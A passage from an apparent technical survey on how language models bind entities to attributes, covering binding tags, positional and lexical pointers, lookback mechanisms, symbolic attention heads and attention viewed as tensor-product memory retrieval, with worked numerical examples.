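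The vectors at the end of an option must therefore contain its letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. It is closer to a VSA than tagging is, since a single vector holds both members of the pair. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model multiplies or adds them, and a sum would be enough with one pair per token. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as two stages, and tests this description by swapping either the letters or the contents of the options.

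### Matching tags by a product

The tag on "Alice" need not be the same vector as the tag on "France". Feng and Steinhardt measured only differences between tags of the same kind, so they could not say how the two were related. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, proposed that a matrix H relates them, such that

b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′)

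is large only when k = k′. This expression is bilinear, which means that it is a weighted sum of products, each taking one entry from either tag.

To find H in Tulu-2-13b, they first moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, which left the model guessing. They then shifted the two names by x and −x and the two countries by y and −y, and measured the average probability of a correct answer, F(x, y). If x and y match under H, the shifts pair the names with their countries again and F rises above one half. For small shifts, F is roughly

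F(x, y) ≈ ½ + xᵀHy,

up to a scale factor, so differentiating once with respect to x and once with respect to y gives H.

The 50 strongest directions of H, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to carry the tags. Swapping only this part of two names' vectors swapped their countries. This exchange worked for every pair of names in texts about three people, although H came from texts about two. In contrast, a subspace trained directly to make the exchange succeed in two-person texts could not swap the second and third names. The small size of the subspace from H also suggests that the earlier random-vector control was a weak test, because a random vector in 5,120 dimensions has only about a tenth of its length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace and would barely have changed the tags.

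Feng and colleagues used H to build propositional probes. Linear probes first detect the names, countries, foods and occupations in a text, and the method then assigns each attribute to the name whose tag matches best. In texts made from simple templates, it recovered all six facts about two people 97 per cent of the time. This fell to 55 per cent when the facts appeared in short stories and 26 per cent in Spanish translations, partly because the linear probes also did worse. When the prompt began by telling the model to answer the opposite, its answers became unreliable but the propositional probes were as accurate as before, so the tags can preserve a pairing that the model gets wrong in its answers.

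The method works poorly with three people, because the similarity score hardly separates the second from the third. It also works poorly when a text introduces Alice and Bob and then says where "the latter" lives before saying where "the former" does. In that case the probes got both countries right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for independent guesses and zero for going purely by order of mention. The tags evidently contain some information about order, and later researchers have argued that they mainly encode order.

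Attention scores are also bilinear, so an attention head could do the matching. Drawing on earlier circuit research, Feng and colleagues say the model retrieves the tag of the person in the question at around layer 15 of 40 and uses it to look up the country at around layer 30. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) looks for the match inside the attention heads of Gemma-9B by shifting their queries and keys from one tag to another.

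Vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image, seem to work similarly. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to detect whether two patches belong to the same object. On DINOv2-Large, a probe that multiplied entries of one patch's vector by entries of the other's was 90.2 per cent accurate, against 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". A linear probe did much worse. It scores each patch separately and adds the scores, and that sum cannot show whether the patches' tags match.

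Li and colleagues also assume that each patch's vector is the sum of a feature part and a binding part. The product appears when two tags are compared, so it isn't necessarily evidence of multiplicative binding, and the tag itself may still be simply added to the features.

### Networks trained from scratch

All these models learned their tags from huge collections of text, so it is hard to know why the tags developed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on artificial tasks and varied the data and the architecture.

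In their main task, each prompt contains one example of the pattern ABA or ABB and the first two tokens of another, which the network has to complete. After "k m k p q" the answer is p, and after "k m m p q" it is q. Each prompt uses fresh tokens. In a 12-layer transformer, three attention heads in one early layer learned to represent the third token's role, A or B, whatever the token was.

To test whether the network used this representation, Li and Webb made the same kind of edit as Feng and Steinhardt. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 prompts of each pattern. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average at every layer and added the ABB average, and they did the reverse in ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the network then gave the answer required by the other pattern.

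| What varied | Least diverse data | Most diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Tokens that always had the same role in training | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The result for 200 prompts means little, since those networks had not learned the task. The second row is more informative. If each token appears only as A or only as B in training, a network can solve the task by memorizing each token's role. Networks trained this way scored near the maximum on familiar kinds of prompt, but those with a vocabulary of 100 failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles.

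Low diversity seems to delay the role vectors more than prevent them. Li and Webb measured the flip rate for each vocabulary when the network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. With much longer training, the rates for vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens also rose sharply. A tiny two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50 showed no such delay, as its flip rate was already 96 per cent when its accuracy levelled off. Li and Webb suggest it was too small to learn the statistical shortcut.

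Architecture mattered much less. The flip rate stayed at 100 per cent when each position had its own feed-forward weights and when queries, keys and values shared one matrix. It was about 90 per cent when a small network replaced the dot product in attention. Li and Webb also trained a multilayer perceptron, which has only feed-forward layers and no attention, on all the tokens concatenated into one vector. Its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs.

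A second task tests the binding of entities to attributes. For the input "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the correct answer is "tall", although the actual tokens were arbitrary. Li and Webb edited the final token, which names the entity being asked about. They subtracted the average vector for questions about the first entity and added the average for questions about the second, or the reverse. They estimated these averages from half of the entities and tested the edit on the other half. The flip rate was 100 per cent for both the transformer and the perceptron. In the transformer, it fell to 44 per cent when each token had served only as an entity or only as an attribute in training, and to 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five.

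Patching individual heads in the transformer suggested a two-step process like the one in Tulu. Two heads in the first layer identified which pair the question was about, and heads in several later layers retrieved the attribute. When Li and Webb reversed the order of the pairs but kept the same tokens, the early heads' output followed the order.

This edit shows less about binding than the exchange in LLaMA does, because it never changes the entities or attributes in the list. If the final token contained the instruction "copy the second token" or "copy the fourth", the network's answer would flip in the same way without any tag on the attributes. This is a real possibility for the perceptron, which has no attention to compare tags across tokens. Its input also puts each token in its own block of numbers, which is the concatenated-slot form of a tensor product. Li and Webb leave open how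 the perceptron performs the lookup, so the two networks may use different mechanisms even though both have a flip rate of 100 per cent.

### A rotation between role subspaces

In the pattern task, the transformer also appears to perform an operation much closer to those of a VSA. After "k m k p q", the residual stream at the last token contains both p and q, each in a subspace for its role. The network can output a token from only one of these subspaces, which already holds q, the correct token for an ABB pattern. For an ABA pattern like this one, Li and Webb propose that the network rotates the subspaces so that p takes q's place.

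A two-dimensional version shows how this could work. Let role A be (1, 0) and role B be (0, 1), and suppose the network reads its output from (0, 1). The vector at the last token is

p⊗(1, 0) + q⊗(0, 1),

so the output is q. A quarter turn of the roles sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which gives

p⊗(0, 1) − q⊗(1, 0),

and the output is now p. Turning back restores the original vector exactly. An added tag would have shifted the vector by the same amount whatever p and q were, whereas the rotation moves the tokens themselves. It is an invertible matrix operation, and it keeps two tokens distinct within a single vector.

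The evidence comes mainly from linear probes that Li and Webb trained on prompts of one pattern and tested on the other. Up to the fifth layer, the probes' predictions followed which token had role A or B. They then changed gradually, and from the eighth layer on they followed which token was the correct answer. Plots of the vectors' main directions of variation show an arc from one arrangement to the other.

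A rotation would produce these results, but so would a network that copied only the correct token into the output subspace. Li and Webb do not report fitting a rotation matrix or testing one with a causal intervention. They also found the rotation only in the pattern task, and they note that large pretrained models apply such patterns with dedicated attention heads instead. The result is a promising sign that transformers can learn a VSA-like operation, but it is not yet evidence that language models bind entities this way.

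### What subtracting a tag recovers

Additive tags meet several criteria for VSA-like binding. The same rule applies to every name, including new ones, and the model uses the result. Tagging is also invertible in a weak sense, because subtracting b_E(0) from the vector at "Alice" leaves f_E(Alice).

Subtracting the tag returns Alice without her tag rather than France, so it is not unbinding. "Alice" comes before "France" in the text, so its vector cannot contain the country. The model has to search the other tokens for a matching tag and copy what it finds there. As with any additive tag, this works only while the name and the country occupy separate tokens. Tagging also doesn't produce a vector for the fact that Alice lives in France that could serve as a filler in a larger structure, such as "Carol doubts that Alice lives in France".

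The evidence doesn't quite establish even that the model adds the tag. Suppose it multiplied instead, entry by entry. Let Alice be (10, 1) and Bob (10, −1), where the large first entry represents what all names share, and let the multiplier be (1, 1) for pair 0 and (1.2, 0.8) for pair 1. Averaged over both names, the difference between the pairs is (2, 0). Adding this to Alice's vector in pair 0 gives (12, 1), while her true vector in pair 1 is (12, 0.8). A later layer would probably treat the two alike, so exchanging tags would succeed and the model would seem to have added a tag even though it had multiplied. The role-swap vectors of Qin and colleagues would also work for this reason.

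An edit can also produce the right answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on ordinary prompts, but many successful edits depended on them. The edits they tested included mean differences like those of Feng and Steinhardt. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on neurons active outside their usual range. This is reassuring, but Liu and Chen studied verb agreement and pronouns, and their check can miss cases where each neuron's activity is normal but the combination is unusual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that the patched variable need not be the only cause of the behaviour.

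The double difference from the earlier test for addition would be more informative than another successful exchange. Computed over two names and two pair numbers, it is zero if the model only adds tags. In the multiplicative example it is (0, 0.4), which is small compared with the apparent tag of (2, 0) but would appear consistently across many names.

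## Position indices, content keys and pointers between tokens

When a text says where Alice lives and then where Bob lives, the first name goes with the first country and the second name with the second country. The tags that Feng and Steinhardt exchanged could therefore stand for "first" and "second", or they could be arbitrary labels that only show which items match. Tags that stand for order would be closer to the engineered schemes, because "first" could serve as a role in a VSA.

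### A direction for order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui looked for order directly in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024). They used texts that put seven objects in seven lettered boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then asked what one of the boxes contained. They took the residual stream at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors lined up along one direction by the box's place in the list, regardless of its letter. Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models showed a similar pattern.

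Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", the object in the second box, and two steps changed it to "map", the object in the third. Three steps gave "map" again, and four gave "string", the fifth object. They think each place in the list covers a range of values on a continuous axis, so a step of fixed size can stay inside one range or jump over the next. Averaged over many texts, each object got its largest boost at roughly the number of steps that separated it from the first.

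If the labels were arbitrary, we would not expect them to lie on a line, or a vector moving away from the first label to reach the second before the third. The result also fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that tags occupy a continuous subspace and stop working when they are too close together. However, Dai and colleagues edited only the question, not the list. Their edit changes which place in the list the model looks up, whereas exchanging tags changes the stored pairs. They also did not study how the listed items acquire their order or which attention heads read it.

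Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction records an item's place in the list or the number of tokens before it. They put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the list, which moves every item later but keeps the order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with an item's place in the list and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

Another control gives a reason not to equate the order index with binding. Dai and colleagues replaced "the apple is in Box E" with sentences that mention an apple and a Box E without relating them. The order values of the objects and the boxes were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. Equal values therefore show that two items came at the same place in their respective lists, not that the text relates them.

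### Three routes to the same answer

Most of this evidence comes from short lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 clauses and found that position alone explains little of how models behave in the middle of a list. They propose that models combine three mechanisms, and they describe each as a causal model, here a small procedure with a single intermediate variable that an experimenter can set.

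In the positional mechanism, the variable P is the number of the clause that contains the word in the question, and the model outputs whatever item of the right type is in that clause. In the lexical mechanism, the variable L is the word itself, which serves as a content key. When the question is what Tim loves, the model outputs the food attached to "Tim", wherever it is in the list. In the reflexive mechanism, the variable R is a pointer to the answer, and the model outputs that item if it occurs in the text.

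In the reflexive mechanism, the model finds a token by using a pointer to that same token. It needs this mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" the vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea. If the question is "Who loves tea?", a search for a person with "tea" attached will therefore fail. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the model works around this in three steps. While reading the list, it copies a pointer to Tim into the vector at "tea". The word "tea" in the question then collects that pointer from the earlier "tea", and the last token uses it to find Tim.

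On an ordinary text all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on pairs of texts like these:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second clause | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third clause | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
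| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the residual stream at the last token of the second text into the run on the original text, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The model should now answer "jam" if that vector contains "clause two", "ale" if it contains "Ann", and "pie" if it contains a pointer to "pie". If it contains nothing relevant, the answer should still be "tea".

The experiment used nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, genres and instruments. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did eight more, including one in which the text was a set of Python dictionaries.

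Position controlled the answer when the copied vector referred to the first or last clause. In the middle of a 20-clause list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers in Gemma-2-2B. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions exactly but came from clauses near the one that position predicted. The effect grew with list length, and linear probes also distinguished middle positions less accurately in longer lists. The other two mechanisms influenced answers mainly in the middle, and their shares depended on the type of question. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its clause, the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last, and both contributed when it came between two other items.

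One would expect that dependence because attention only looks backward, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues supported this explanation with a further experiment on Gemma-2-2B, in which they stopped certain tokens from attending to others. When the answer comes first in its clause, the word in the question has to get a pointer from its earlier occurrence. Blocking that step in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer comes later, the word in the question is already the content key and needs no pointer. Accuracy was still 90 per cent when they blocked that word from attending to any of the listed items at any layer.

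A vector that makes the model say "pie" might still contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer was a word, such as "cod", that did not occur in the original text. Copying the vector at the same layer no longer made the model produce the second text's answer, but copying it one layer later did. Since the model could output a word absent from the original text, the vector at the earlier layer must have contained a pointer whose target was missing from that text.

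### How well the three mechanisms predict the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms into one formula for the score of the item in clause i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

i_L and i_R are the clauses that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out, and each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive terms therefore each raise the score of only one clause. The positional term is a bell curve centred on clause P, and its width σ changes with P. The weights w_lex and w_ref also depend on the clause.

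They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers in the music task. For each of the 8,000 combinations of P, i_L and i_R in a 20-clause list, they averaged the model's probabilities over 150 interventions. They set aside part of these data for testing. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means they are identical.

| Mechanisms in the formula | Answer first in clause | Answer in middle | Answer last |
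|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, one exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress the contrast between the full formula and exact position alone, which they call the prevailing view and which does worse than assigning equal probabilities. This comparison slightly understates how useful position is. Exact position does badly mostly because it has to pick out a single clause, and a blurred position does much better without the other mechanisms. Still, no version without all three mechanisms does well on every type of question.

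The formula's fit is also limited to average probabilities among the listed items, under interventions that make the mechanisms point to different items. In normal use the mechanisms point to the same item, and when the researchers made two of them point to one item, the model consistently chose it.

The pattern held when filler sentences between the clauses made the text ten times longer. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and position was almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be one reason language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long inputs.

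### Addresses, pointers and payloads

An index or a content key at the last token has an effect only when attention uses it to fetch something. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process and named it the lookback. The model first copies a piece of reference information, such as "first character", to an earlier token, where it is called the address, and to a later token, where it is called the pointer. The earlier token also holds some useful content, called the payload. The pointer forms the query and the address forms a key. They need not be identical, as long as their dot product is high after the learned matrices have transformed them. Attention then copies the payload to the later token, a step programmers call dereferencing a pointer.

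A model processes a story before it receives any questions about it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that lookbacks are useful for this reason, because the model can leave content where it is, with an address beside it, and retrieve it only when a question requires it.

Their stories have two characters who each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they found two lookbacks in sequence. The vector at each drink contains the order indices of its character, its container and the drink itself. When a question names a character and a container, the first lookback uses their indices to find the right drink's token, but its payload is only that drink's order index. The second lookback uses this index as its pointer to fetch the word, such as "coffee".

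The clearest evidence comes from an edit at the last token. The original story mentioned two drinks, "beer" and then "coffee", and the correct answer was "coffee". A second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the second story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector already held the word by then. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story but is the result of looking up "first drink" in the original.

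They also tested the address by reversing the two sentences of a story and replacing the vector at each drink with the vector the same drink had in the reversed version. This keeps the word but changes its indices. Between layers 33 and 38, the swap made the model answer with the other drink. A similar swap at the characters and containers worked between layers 20 and 34, but only if the vectors at the drinks stayed fixed. Otherwise the change reached both the address and the pointer, so they still matched. Feng and Steinhardt's double exchange restored the original answers for the same reason.

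A third lookback appears when the story says that one character can see what the other does. Copying the vectors of that sentence from another story changed the answer only up to layer 23, and copying the vectors of the question changed it only after layer 31. Between these layers, only making both edits together changed the answer. A mechanism that needs a matching address and pointer would behave this way, because changing only one breaks the match.

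Prakash and colleagues report further results from Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But all these stories have only two characters and two containers, and order indices are most reliable in that setting. In a longer list, the pointer would presumably also need content keys like those in *Mixing Mechanisms*.

### Roles defined by a pattern

A place in a list is a very simple role. In the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb used, an item's role depends on which other items it matches. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, identified the attention heads that apply such patterns in large language models. They gave Llama-3.1 70B two complete examples of a pattern and the first two tokens of a third, using tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary. The model completed the third example correctly 95 per cent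 of the time.

The proposed mechanism has three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare each token with the others in its example. In "k m k", the third token matches the first, so the heads write information about the first position into the third token's vector, but little about *k* itself. This information represents role A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last items of the complete examples and predict the role of the next token. In late layers, retrieval heads attend to the token with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

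Yang and colleagues looked for the first two kinds of head using pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles. For example, the final *k* has role A in "k m k" and role B in "m k k". If copying a head's output from one prompt to the other pushes the model towards the answer that the other role requires, the head must carry the role, since the token is the same. They looked for retrieval heads by keeping the pattern and swapping the two tokens of the unfinished example. The expected effects appeared in that order through the layers. The later version of the paper extends the analysis to 13 models and to analogies between letter strings and between words. The results are clear for Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 but less clear for GPT-2.

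In the first version of their paper, which covered only Llama3-70B, Yang and colleagues also found that disabling the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to get the same result. However, the roles were not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were similar mainly when the roles matched, but also to some extent when the tokens matched. In a VSA, the role vector is the same whatever the filler is, so Yang and colleagues are right to call this an approximate version of symbol processing.

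Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* followed the three stages as the number of examples in the prompt grew. The heads were already working with far fewer examples than the model needed to become accurate, and the contribution of individual heads increased up to eightfold between one example and ten. With a single example, accuracy rose from 17 to 88 per cent when Wessel copied in activations from a prompt with a different number of examples. The model therefore seems to have the mechanism from the start, with the examples making it stronger.

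Yang and colleagues describe the roles as pointers, because a role at the end of the prompt refers to a token elsewhere. Their experiments locate the heads that use the roles, but don't test how a role is attached to its token. They assume the attachment uses the additive tags of Feng and Steinhardt, and note that this requires a separate vector for each token.

### Variables in short programs

Models do not always leave the content in place and pass a pointer. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on programs with 16 assignments and a final query. Each assignment sets a variable to either a digit or another variable. For example, if a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q among irrelevant lines, z is 8. The chains had up to four steps, and the trained network was right more than 99.9 per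 cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues changed only the digit at the start of the chain and copied vectors from the changed run into the original one. The output changed when they copied the vector at "8", then at "b" in the second line, and then at "q" in the third, each at a later layer. The network was evidently passing the digit itself along the chain, because a vector that held only a pointer to the line "b = 8" would be the same in both runs, and copying it would have no effect. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and the third step, which suggests that the network represents a variable and its value in a similar way at different steps. In the longest chains, however, the signal disappeared after the second line, so this account is incomplete for them.

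The vector at the right-hand side of an assignment holds both the value and the name of the variable on the left. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the name. Swapping only the first set between programs changed the output as intended 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the second did so 87 per cent. The vector therefore stores the pair as concatenated slots. But with 10 possible digits and 26 possible names, every symbol could have its own direction, so the swaps cannot show whether the network would handle a new name by the same rule.

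Early in training, the network learned to answer with the digit in the first line, a shortcut that involves no binding. This answer was often correct because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs, and accuracy stayed near 56 per cent for a long time. The later mechanism did not replace the shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, the fully trained network still usually sent that digit straight to the last token in the earliest layers. A network can therefore reach near-perfect accuracy on a binding task without using binding for some of its answers.

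### Blurred positions and noisy roles

Of these signals, the position index has the clearest counterpart in the engineered schemes. If a VSA stores a list with positions as roles, it retrieves the sixth item by unbinding the sixth role. The index also generalises as a role should, since the index for "second drink" in one story picks out the second drink in another, whatever that drink is.

The errors are similar too, though only if the VSA has badly chosen roles. Roles that are not at right angles produce the intrusions that Smolensky analysed. Suppose that neighbouring positions have a cosine of 0.6, positions two apart 0.2, and all others 0. A request for the sixth item then returns

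f₆ + 0.6(f₅ + f₇) + 0.2(f₄ + f₈).

This has the same shape as the bell curve that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted. A request for the first item returns f₁ + 0.6f₂ + 0.2f₃, with half as much interference, because the first item has neighbours on only one side. This may partly explain why models do better at the ends of a list than in the middle.

VSA designers avoid the problem by choosing random role vectors, so that the sixth position is no more similar to the seventh than to the twentieth. Language models seem to place positions along a continuous scale and use content keys where that scale is too coarse. The interference also arises differently, because the VSA adds neighbouring items together, whereas the model keeps items in separate tokens but can fail to select the right one to read.

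### What a pointer leaves out

The comparison fails because unbinding recovers the filler from the bound vector itself, which is not possible with the signal at the last token. Between layers 34 and 52 of Llama-3-70B, the last token contains something like "first drink". The same vector leads to "tea" in one story and "beer" in another. No operation on that vector alone could return either word, because the vector encodes only where the content is. The content key in the lexical mechanism has the same limitation, since "Ann" leads to ale in one text and pie in another.

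Reflexive pointers are a partial exception. "Pie" was in the second clause of one text and the third clause of the other, and the pointer still led to it, so the pointer must identify the word rather than its location. A researcher with a list of such pointers for known words could probably match a given pointer to its word, much as a cleanup memory identifies a noisy vector. The model evidently cannot do this, because "cod" did not appear as an answer at the earlier layer.

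A defender of the VSA comparison can reply that engineered systems use pointers as well. Suppose that a database gives every person's record a random label and stores Ann's record as

age⊙30 + friend⊙K,

where K is the label of Tim's record. Multiplying by "friend" returns K plus noise. K contains nothing about Tim, but a separate memory can use it to fetch Tim's record, from which another multiplication recovers his age. This is a perfectly good VSA, and its two steps look a lot like the two lookbacks in Llama-3-70B, where the first search returns an index and the second uses the index to fetch a word.

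The reply shows that pointers don't count against VSA-like binding, but not that they are evidence for it. In the database, the label K was retrieved from a vector that also contained Ann's age, and only the binding kept the two apart. In the lookback, attention selects one token among several, and each drink's token contains the indices of a single character, container and drink. The model can therefore retrieve what it needs without separating several pairs stored in one vector.

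The last token, just before the first lookback, may be the best place to look for something closer to a VSA. By layer 34, it contains a character index and a container index, and the model has to distinguish "first character, second container" from "second character, first container". This is a small role–filler structure whose fillers are indices. If the two indices occupy separate subspaces, the structure is a tensor product in the same modest sense as concatenated slots. The swaps described above changed both indices together, so they do not show whether the subspaces are separate. Changing one index at a time would show whether the model can read each separately.

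## Attention as retrieval from an outer-product memory

Without the softmax function, attention is exactly tensor-product unbinding, so it is more closely related to unbinding than the comparison with pointers suggests.

### Attention without softmax

Softmax normally turns the dot products of a query q with the keys into weights for the values. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, work out what happens without the softmax. Each value's weight is then simply its dot product, and the output is

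y = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q).

The same q appears in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

y = S q, where S = v₁⊗k₁ + v₂⊗k₂ + … + vₙ⊗kₙ.

S is a TPR with the values as fillers and the keys as roles, and multiplying it by q is unbinding. The head can add each token's outer product to S as the token arrives and then discard the key and value. This is called linear attention because the total work grows linearly with the length of the text, whereas with softmax it grows with the square of the length.

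Suppose a head reads that Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand. Let the value at "France" be (3, 1) and its key (1, 0), and let the value at "Thailand" be (1, 2) and its key (0, 1). Then

S = rows (3, 1) and (1, 2).

A question about Bob produces the query (0, 1), and S q is (1, 2), which is Thailand exactly.

Now let the two keys overlap, with (0.8, 0.6) as the key at "Thailand". The memory becomes

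S = rows (3.8, 0.6) and (2.6, 1.2),

and a query equal to that key returns (3.4, 2.8), which is Thailand plus 0.8 times France. This vector has a cosine of 0.93 with France and 0.91 with Thailand, so a system that picked the closest known country would choose the wrong one. The error is the intrusion that Smolensky analysed in 1990, and it is large here because France has the longer vector.

S still contains the correct pairing. The query (0, 1.67), the dual of Bob's key, returns (1, 2) again. A head could learn to produce such queries, because it computes queries and keys with different matrices. For a fixed set of independent keys that span the space, the inverse of k₁⊗k₁ + k₂⊗k₂ + … turns every key into its dual. A head could therefore perform exact unbinding if its roles, such as "first" and "second", were the same in every text. It could not do so for keys built from names that vary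 between texts, because the dual of each key depends on all the others.

Schlag and colleagues point out that the designer of a classic TPR knows the structure in advance, whereas a linear transformer learns all the vectors. The architecture guarantees an outer-product memory, but it doesn't guarantee that the keys work as roles. If a head gave every token nearly the same key, each query would return a multiple of the sum of all the values, and S would not bind any value to a role.

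### How many pairs fit

Schlag and colleagues tested how many pairs such a memory can hold. They trained models to read a list of key–value pairs and then give the value for one of the keys. The models used keys of 64 numbers, which allow at most 64 independent roles. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs.

That is far more than random roles would allow. By Smolensky's formula, the expected intrusions in 64 dimensions add up to the size of the correct filler when the memory holds about 10 pairs. The trained models could do better because every list used the same keys, which training could push towards right angles with one another. The experiment doesn't show how many new keys such a memory could handle.

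Practical linear transformers first pass the queries and keys through a function φ, which keeps the weights positive and can also lengthen the vectors. The φ that Schlag and colleagues propose multiplies entries in pairs. For a key (a, b) it gives four numbers,

r(a)r(b), r(−a)r(b), r(a)r(−b), r(−a)r(−b),

where r is the ReLU function. At most one of the four is above zero, so keys from different quadrants of the plane end up at right angles. For example, (2, 1) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0) and (2, −1) becomes (0, 0, 2, 0), although the original vectors had a cosine of 0.6. When larger versions of this function lengthened the 64 numbers to 128, 256 and 384, errors began as the number of pairs approached each of these new limits. Softmax attention did better than every linear version while using the original 64 numbers, although it had trouble converging fully with more than 500 pairs.

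### What softmax changes

In the example with overlapping keys, the query about Bob scores 0.8 with the key at "France" and 1 with the key at "Thailand". Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.45 and 0.55, and the output is still closer to France. If the query vector is 20 times longer, the scores are 16 and 20, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98, and the output is (1.04, 1.98), almost exactly the vector for Thailand. In linear attention, the longer query would return the same mixture, multiplied by 20. A softmax head can therefore learn how sharply to select by adjusting the lengths of its queries and keys.

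This sharpening resembles a cleanup memory. Schlag and colleagues mention that earlier research connected self-attention to the modern Hopfield network, a memory that stores a set of patterns and moves a noisy input towards the pattern it most resembles. If the columns of a matrix X are the patterns and z is the noisy input, one step gives

X softmax(β Xᵀz),

where β sets the sharpness. This is attention with the same vectors as keys and values. If β is large and one pattern is clearly the closest, the result is almost exactly that pattern.

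A VSA cleans up the filler after unbinding it, whereas attention cleans up the role, by comparing the query with the keys, before it reads the filler. Attention needs no list of fillers and can return a value vector unlike any that occurred in training. But it can't repair an ambiguous match. If two keys match the query equally well, the head returns the average of their values, even if that average doesn't correspond to any word.

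Softmax also requires the model to keep each key and value separately until a query arrives. Every weight depends on an exponential of k·q and on the total over all the keys, so the query can no longer be factored out of the sum. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's technical commentary on a Moonshot AI model, gives sizes for a comparison. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, a softmax head stores 256 more numbers for every token, while S always has 16,384, so the softmax memory is larger after 64 tokens. Keeping the pairs separate prevents them from interfering with one another in storage, and the head never has to form a fixed-size vector containing several of them.

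A defender of the VSA reading could reply that the outer-product memory is still there in principle. The exponential expands into

exp(k·q) = 1 + k·q + (k·q)²/2 + …,

and (k·q)² is the dot product of k⊗k with q⊗q. The same holds for the higher powers. Apart from the division by the total, softmax attention is thus equivalent to unbinding from a TPR whose roles consist of k, k⊗k, k⊗k⊗k and so on. These roles have infinitely many dimensions, and any set of different keys gives independent roles, which helps to explain why softmax attention can hold so many pairs. The equivalence is correct, but it describes only what the head computes. The network never forms the infinite table, so nobody could find it by examining the network's vectors.

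### How added tags enter the score

The same arithmetic explains how attention could use the additive tags that Feng and Steinhardt found. Let x be the vector that produces the query and y the vector that produces a key. The score is xᵀMy, where M combines the head's query and key matrices. If x is the sum of some content c and a tag s, and y is the sum of content a and a tag t, the score has four terms:

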